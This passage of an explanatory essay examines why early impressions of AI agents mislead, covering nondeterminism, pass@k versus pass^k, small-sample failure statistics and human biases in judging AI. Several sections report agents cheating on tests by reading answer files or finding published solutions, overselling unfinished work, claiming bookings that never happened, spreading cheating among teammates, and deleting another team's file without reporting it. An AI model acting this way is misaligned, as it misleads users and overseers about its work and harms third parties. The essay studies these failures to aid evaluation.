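# Why first impressions of AI capability diverge from reliability in sustained use

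## How does a first impression differ from a record of reliability?

A first impression of an AI system is a judgment someone forms from a demonstration, a ranking or the first few uses. A record of reliability comes from sustained use, meaning weeks or months in which a person or an organisation uses the system for its own tasks. The two often differ, even when no one was careless or dishonest, because they measure different properties.

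Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds across repeated runs, varied conditions and time. The US standards agency NIST uses a similar engineering definition, in which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given period and under given conditions. One success is enough to establish capability but not reliability, which is a claim about many occasions.

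### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. For example, it might look up an order, read the refund policy and issue the refund. The scaffold, which some developers call the harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

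Anyone who tries an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out. The scaffold can make a large difference. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. It then repeated the tasks with an extra tool that let the agent write and run code. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 69% to 81% of attempts, moving it from third place to first. A person who reports that Opus 4.8 "can't do this" has tested it with only one scaffold.

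### Why the same prompt gives different results

Unlike a spreadsheet formula, a language model usually does not return the same answer every time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one.

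In practice, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers handle many users at once. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits of the total. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can cascade into different chains of reasoning, and so into different accuracy.

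Agents add further variation because their tools may respond differently or at different speeds between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Most researchers nevertheless report results from a single run per task, according to the paper. Scores also depend on the machines used. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on one coding test between the best-equipped and worst-equipped machines.

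These are swings in averages over many tasks, where much of the luck cancels out. For someone who tries one prompt once, nothing cancels.

### Two systems that both score 80%

Suppose two systems face the same 100 tasks. System A always solves 80 of them and always fails the other 20. System B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. Both average 80%, so they would tie in a ranking by average score.

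Two other measures pull them apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a task with success probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k,$$

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With a single attempt the two measures are equal. With five attempts, System A scores 80% on both, since retrying never rescues the 20 hopeless tasks and repetition never spoils the 80 safe ones. System B scores $1-0.2^5$, or 99.97%, on pass@5 and $0.8^5$, or about 33%, on pass^5.

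The difference matters in daily work. People who use System A soon learn which jobs to do by hand, because it always completes the same 80 and always fails the same 20. Someone who gives System B the same job on each of a month's 20 working days has about a 1% chance of seeing no failures, and can't predict which days it will fail. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, which is one reason *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately.

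Testers have to estimate $p$ from repeated runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that if $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, putting $c/n$ into the formula for pass@k gives estimates that are consistently too low. The paper instead uses the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs from the $n$ that contain at least one success, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, with the matching estimate $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of sets in which every run succeeds. If a task has four successes in five runs, all ten possible pairs of runs contain a success and six contain two, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100% and that of pass^2 is 60%.

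Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, and they differ in which one they resemble. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program played the customer, and software checked the final state of the company's records. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

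| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra looks like System A and Kimi-K3 like System B. The pass^20 column slightly overstates Kimi-K3's reliability because the method gives some credit for 19 successes out of 20. Kimi-K3 solved 13% of the tasks every time. Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved are possible, since Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of them at least once.

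On some work, the gap between a first impression and a record of reliability almost disappears. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times out of five, and six never. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was only 88.0%. A single attempt at one of these tasks would nearly always have shown how the other four would turn out, at least in the same set-up. With a faster connection between the agent and the desktop, the number of tasks it solved every time fell from 42 to 40.

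Pass^k covers only part of reliability because it measures repeated attempts at one task, each from a fresh start. A high score doesn't show how the system would handle a messier version of the task, or the same task six months later.

### When one success is enough

A demonstration can show whether a system can ever do a task. System A will pass if the presenter picks the right task, and System B will pass on any task if the presenter may try a few times. The user needs to know whether the system will succeed each time on their own work. Software teams face the same distinction. In Anthropic's account, tasks that once tested "Can we do this at all?" later test "Can we still do this reliably?"

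The presenter's question is sometimes the right one. A researcher who wants an idea for a proof can discard nineteen bad suggestions to get one good one. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can let an agent retry until the tests pass, and Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with this kind of work. System B is the better choice for these users because it will complete almost any task within five attempts.

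Two conditions have to hold, though. Checking must be easy, because a correct answer among five is of little use to a person who cannot tell which one it is. A failed attempt must also do no harm. Li and colleagues gave the agent a clean copy of the records before every attempt, but a hotel with real guests does not have that option. In 43% of the failed runs they analysed, the agent had made a change that the task did not call for. A second attempt at a real hotel would begin with that change still in the records.

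Seeing a model complete a task once gives a buyer weak grounds to expect that the next version will complete it every time. *TRACE* (2026) describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as "latent competence", which a model has but cannot apply reliably, and tries to close that gap. This is a sensible goal for developers, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes the present model and neither predicts nor bounds what it will achieve after more training.

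### Three sources of the gap

When experience contradicts a first impression, users tend to say that the tool got worse or was never any good. In doing so, they conflate three possibilities: the early sample may have been unrepresentative, they may have misread it, or the system's behaviour may have changed. The distinction matters because more trials would fix the first problem but help very little with the other two.

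A user can get an unrepresentative sample without making a mistake. Half of all users who try System B three times will see three real successes. The number of trials needed to expose a given failure rate can be calculated. It is harder to work out what people conclude about untried tasks from the ones they have tried, and how far the choice of examples in demonstrations and rankings skews the sample before a user sees it. Small samples will mislead people less if newer models are narrowing the gap between their best and typical attempts.

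It is easy to mistake an agent's failure for success. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Li and colleagues looked at 79,853 failed runs and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed something in the records and then ended the conversation cleanly. In 67%, the last response from a tool also showed no explicit error. An observer relying on these signs would have counted these runs as successes. The signs are deliberately crude, and an attentive customer would notice some of the failures, but perhaps only when the refund did not arrive. Whether users correct such misjudgments over time depends on how their opinions shift after the first weeks, how their trust responds to errors they notice, and whether they can tell how much a tool is helping them.

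A system's behaviour has changed only if its error rate has changed. This may happen within one long conversation or project, as material accumulates, or over the life of a product, when the supplier replaces the model or alters the scaffold. A long task can also fail more often than a short one simply because it has more steps, so a higher failure rate in long projects does not by itself show that the system has changed. Records of organisations that went from a pilot, a limited trial before wider adoption, to daily use need similar care, because the work and the users often change along with the software. A test meant to catch failures that emerge in sustained use has to last long enough for them to appear.

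All three sources of the gap can also make a first impression too low. One user in five will see System B fail at the first attempt. A user who begins with one of System A's 20 bad tasks will see it fail every time, and may never discover the other 80. Judges can also mark good work as bad. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer. In the same guide, Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable agent. Changed behaviour can have the same effect. The code tool in Zheng and colleagues' test raised the success rate of all 11 models, so a user who had rejected any of them without the tool would have had reason to try that model again with it.

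## How much can a handful of trials reveal about failures?

Someone who tries a new agent ten times and gets ten good results knows that it can do the job. But probability theory limits what those ten successes can show about how often it will fail.

Let $p$ be the chance that any one trial fails, and suppose that no trial affects another. All $n$ trials then succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails 5% of the time will pass ten trials in a row 60% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time will still do so 35% of the time. Ten clean trials are therefore weak evidence against either rate. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

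$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ten trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

For longer tests, $p$ is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05$. The right side is very close to −3, and when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

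| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure ($\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99 = 298.07$, rounded up). Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. After ten trials with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is 26%, and with one failure in ten it rises to 39%.

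The same arithmetic applies to early failures. A user whose first three attempts all fail can rule out only success rates above 63%. If they give up then, they may be abandoning a tool that works more than half the time.

### Ten runs with an agent that sometimes cheats

Some failures are rare enough that most users will not meet them early on. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents from 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The last two columns below are calculated from the formula,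 assuming a user draws scenarios at random from Gray Swan's set.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance that ten runs show no cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 66% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.005% | 4 |

Ten runs are more than enough to show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats, but they are nearly useless for comparing Astra with Fable 5.2. Although one cheats five times as often as the other, someone who gave each model ten runs would see no cheating from either about 61% of the time. Even Gray Swan's much larger test leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Ten runs would show no cheating 89% of the time if the true rate were 1.2%, and 44% of the time if it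 were 7.8%.

These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and a user's own work may offer more or fewer temptations. Rates in real use also differ widely between settings, so a rate from one can be a poor guide to another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied a related behaviour, overselling, in which a coding agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. Severe cases turned up in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The two sets of sessions had different mixes of models, users and tasks, and it is unclear which of these caused the gap.

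The calculation also assumes that the user notices every case of cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A user who looked only at the free space would have recorded a success. If users notice half of all cases, Fable 5.2's cheating rate looks like 2.05%, and ten runs appear clean 81% of the time. Ten apparently clean runs would then rule out only true rates above 52%.

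Closer inspection can greatly change the count. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs one by one. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered different models and runs, so thoroughness may not explain the whole difference. Automated reviewers also miss cases, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

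### Why ten trials may count as one

So far we have assumed that each trial is a fresh, random draw from the work the system will do. Real testers rarely choose tasks that way. They try a few that come to mind, often easy and similar ones, and then repeat the ones they like.

Repeating one task adds little information about how often a model fails when its failures cluster in particular tasks, as Claude Opus 5's did in Li and colleagues' test. The model failed a third of the time overall, but someone who picked one of the tasks at random and ran it 20 times would have had nearly an even chance of seeing no failures. If every task had carried the same risk, that chance would have been about one in 3,500.

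Clustering affects the cheating figures in the same way. An average of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean a 4% risk in each, or that the agent always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Ten runs of a randomly chosen scenario will show no cheating 66% of the time in the first case and 96% of the time in the second. For a given average failure rate, the more the rate varies between tasks, the more often repeated trials of one task will show no failures. The $n$ in the formula should therefore count separate draws from the user's real work. Ten versions of the same easy request may provide little more information than one.

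Trials can also influence each other directly when agents share a workspace. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw a cheat that had passed as acceptable work, 94% went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't show how often they will cheat when a company lets hundreds of them read each other's work.

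### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, then by the rule of three the cars would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

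That is the easiest case, because it assumes that no one dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Testers would need 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer. If the death rate were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then.

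Testing for more common failures takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that they match human drivers on those measures. A large fleet now covers such distances quickly. IIHS, a US road safety institute, reports that Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, the 275 million miles needed to test for deaths would take about seven years.

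The better a system gets, the more testing it takes to show how good it is. This is less of a problem for most office work than for cars, because a 1% failure rate may be tolerable and an automated test can run 299 trials in a day. But a company that wants to know how often an agent will wipe a customer database cannot find out from a week of trials. Its problem is closer to the one Kalra and Paddock described for cars.

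### What people conclude from small samples

Few people do these calculations in their heads, and training in statistics does not guarantee good intuitions. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982), Tversky and Kahneman asked two small groups, at meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association, about an experiment on 20 people that had given a significant result ($z=2.23$). They asked how likely it was that another 10 people, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

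A better answer is about even odds. If the true effect is exactly as large as it appeared in the first experiment, halving the sample divides the expected statistic by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 1.58. The threshold for significance is 1.645, so the second result will reach it only about 47% of the time. The respondents expected a small sample to resemble the whole population far more closely than chance allows, which the title calls the law of small numbers. Two small groups at conferences are weak evidence, and answering a question about significance tests is quite different from judging a chatbot. Still, the respondents drew conclusions from samples in their work.

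In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues put people in a position closer to that of someone trying out a tool. They asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles, with real money at stake. The study used six pairs, and each student saw three of them. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for money.

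One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. This is much like choosing between steady extra work and an agent that usually adds no work but occasionally does real damage. Among students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had only sampled it.

The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. Across the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. When that outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

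Arithmetic partly explains why so many of them undercounted. If 1,000 people each sample a 10% event 20 times, Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 will see it once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. More people come away too confident than too worried, although the average count is right. Among early users of an AI tool, the 323 would be the ones who dismiss it.

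Psychologists disagree about whether this arithmetic fully explains the effect. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that unlucky samples explained almost all of it. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds they had seen. The estimates tracked the samples closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this account, people remember their trials well but misjudge the risk because the trials contained too few failures. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for sampling error.

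The disagreement hardly matters for first impressions, because rare failures seldom show up in a short trial either way. It matters more for sustained use. If Fox and Hadar are right, a user who has seen enough failures, or read a published failure rate, should judge the risk about as well as anyone who knows the odds. If Barron and Ursino are right, users will stay somewhat complacent even after longer experience.

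### Can a few well-chosen trials say more?

The main objection to the calculations above is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but they point out that earlier analyses left out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines that knowledge with the test results while guarding against optimism. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

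Ten trials are useful to a buyer who thinks an agent is either good, failing 0.1% of the time, or bad, failing 20% of the time. A good agent passes all ten 99% of the time and a bad one 11% of the time, so ten clean trials multiply the odds in favour of "good" by about nine. If the buyer began at even odds, the chance that the agent is bad falls from 50% to 10%. If sound evidence had already put that chance at 10%, it falls to about 1%.

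Now suppose the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 1%. Ten clean trials multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by only 1.09, so the buyer's belief barely changes. A handful of trials can distinguish a good system from a bad one, but not from an excellent one. Confidence that a system is excellent has to come from elsewhere. One of the researchers behind this approach acknowledged the same problem for cars in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writing that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence.

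Before running any trials, buyers of AI agents are often surest about the scaffold, the software around the model. If that software blocks every refund above $100, the buyer can be nearly certain that the agent will not issue a larger one through that system, and a few trials are enough to check the block. Published failure rates also help when the tests resemble the buyer's work. Buyers have less prior evidence about behaviour that depends on the model's judgment, such as whether it will report a mistake.

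Choosing the trials well can help even more than prior confidence. Suppose a hotel agent always fails when a guest has two bookings under one name, which is true of 2% of guests. A tester who picks guests at random needs 149 trials for a 95% chance of meeting the problem, while one who suspects the problem needs only one. A short test works best in cases like this, and experienced testers are valuable for guessing where the weak spots are. But a tester who has spent years with human clerks will look for the mistakes that clerks make, which may not be the ones the agent makes.

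## How do people generalise from the answers they have seen?

A user who remembers every early result correctly still has to guess how well an AI will do on tasks they haven't tried. For example, someone who has watched an agent summarise ten contracts must decide whether to let it draft one. This kind of guess usually works with a human colleague, because a person who can explain a contract clause can probably also spot a bad one. People reason about AI in much the same way, but abilities that usually go together in people don't always go together in AI.

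Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why we can learn so much about a person from a short exam. People misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. The same exam is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

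Seven models in one study correctly defined 94.2% of the concepts they were given, which came from literature, game theory and psychology. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked for an example of it. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then couldn't write one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on them.

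### How one answer changes expectations about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) directly measured how people go from seeing a model's answer to one question to forming a belief about how it will do on another. They call this the "human generalization function". Participants in their online survey first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples of these generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

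For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find the pairs where they did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would change their estimates. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes people's estimates more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

BERT also stood in for people in the final step. The researchers gave test questions to eight models, used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer, and compared those expectations with the models' real answers. The score for each question was

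$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. Someone with these priorities would use the model only if $b$ were at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. That is 50% when both kinds of answer count equally and 99% when a wrong answer counts 99 times as much. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

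GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models with the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst with the 99% threshold (0.379), where a small model called Alpaca had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

They illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus may also trust it with single-variable calculus, and so get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

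The example shows that the effect is possible, but the measurements are weak evidence that it matters much. All eight scores at the 99% threshold lie within 0.013 of each other. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, regardless of how many there are. GPT-4 could answer more questions than the smaller models, so a cautious user might still have seen fewer errors with it. The models are also now several generations old.

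In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a newer mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion by another route. Their worker divides limited effort between projects and puts less into each one when the AI seems more capable. If the worker overestimates the AI, a better AI can lower total output over a certain range, because the worker withdraws effort too quickly. Underestimating it only slows the gains. This result follows from the model's assumptions and doesn't show how often the effect occurs in real workplaces.

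### Expecting one general ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used item response theory to estimate the abilities that people think an AI has. In this theory, which many standardised exams rely on, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The AI systems were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

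Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, but they were slower to learn what their partner was good and bad at. They expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the true patterns were similar. After one round with the weaker AI systems, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates were already too low. By the last round they distinguished between topics, but not enough.

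*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people's beliefs about an assistant's accuracy also carry over from one kind of task to another. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When participants' estimate of the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict for real products, because a model that is good at one thing is often good at others.

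### Judging AI by what people find difficult

If a colleague can't add, it is reasonable to doubt their algebra. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason this way about ChatGPT. The August 2023 version solved 82% of 414 school maths problems, and how hard people found a problem was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised them more than a success on an easy one.

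In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and found out after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those shares were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people. Giving the AI every problem produced only about 1.2 fewer correct answers in 20 than the best policy, so participants could easily miss the mistake.

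The same habit can make people reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, whereas advice on baby food is baffling. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but only 39% of participants who saw baffling answers chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones.

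A later experiment found less evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their general expectations of AI fell more after the easy failures. The bids may have been similar because the tool's errors, unlike ChatGPT's maths errors, were linked to difficulty, so participants could learn which diagrams it would fail on, even when those were the simplest.

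### A frontier that is hard to see

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". Although the consultants were highly trained, they could not reliably tell which side of the boundary a task was on.

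GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may easily solve the tasks it failed. Their ability is still uneven, however. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra always solved some of the business tasks and never solved others.

### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Some delegated decisions, such as how much risk to take with savings, have no correct answer. The user then has to predict what the AI will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions and then to predict what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. To see whether the predictions lay closer to human or AI choices, they calculated

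$$1-\frac{|P-Y|}{|P-Y|+|P-X|},$$

where $P$ is the average prediction, $Y$ is the AI's average choice and $X$ is the average human choice. The result is 0 if people predict that the AI will choose just as humans do, and 1 if they predict its choices perfectly. In one problem, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. This works out at 0.20, the highest score of the nine. The lowest was 0.08.

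He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They also found self-projection, in which generous participants expected a more generous AI and people who took more risks expected it to take more risks. GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently. But self-projection may well persist, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same AI.

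### Fluency as a sign of ability

People attributed minds to fluent programs long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's words into a question or a prompt to continue. Someone who mentioned their mother might get a request to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, had a few exchanges with it and then asked him to leave the room.

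ELIZA knew nothing about families, whereas modern models have real ability behind their fluency. Even so, their wrong answers can be just as well written as their right ones. Conversation also makes advice more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that chats with an AI adviser changed people's minds substantially more often than one-line hints giving the adviser's answer. This doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because a chat also contains arguments and sometimes flattery.

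### Does experience correct these inferences?

Experience helps when people find out whether the AI was right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants discussed five difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advisers with a record of good advice 67% of the time and those with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without the correct answers, they followed the good advisers 38% of the time and the bad ones 48%. The questions were hard enough that people couldn't easily check the advice themselves, and people are most likely to want advice on questions like these.

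People learn slowly even from full feedback. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every trial, but they changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have, given how firmly they had held their first beliefs. People may learn even less from ordinary use. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately.

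Outside the laboratory, users also decide which feedback they get. Qi and Wang point to a 2026 model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. For example, someone who gives up on an AI for spreadsheets after one bad formula won't see any good ones it might have written later, and a user who stops checking its summaries won't find the errors in them.

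## How do demonstrations and rankings favour a good first impression?

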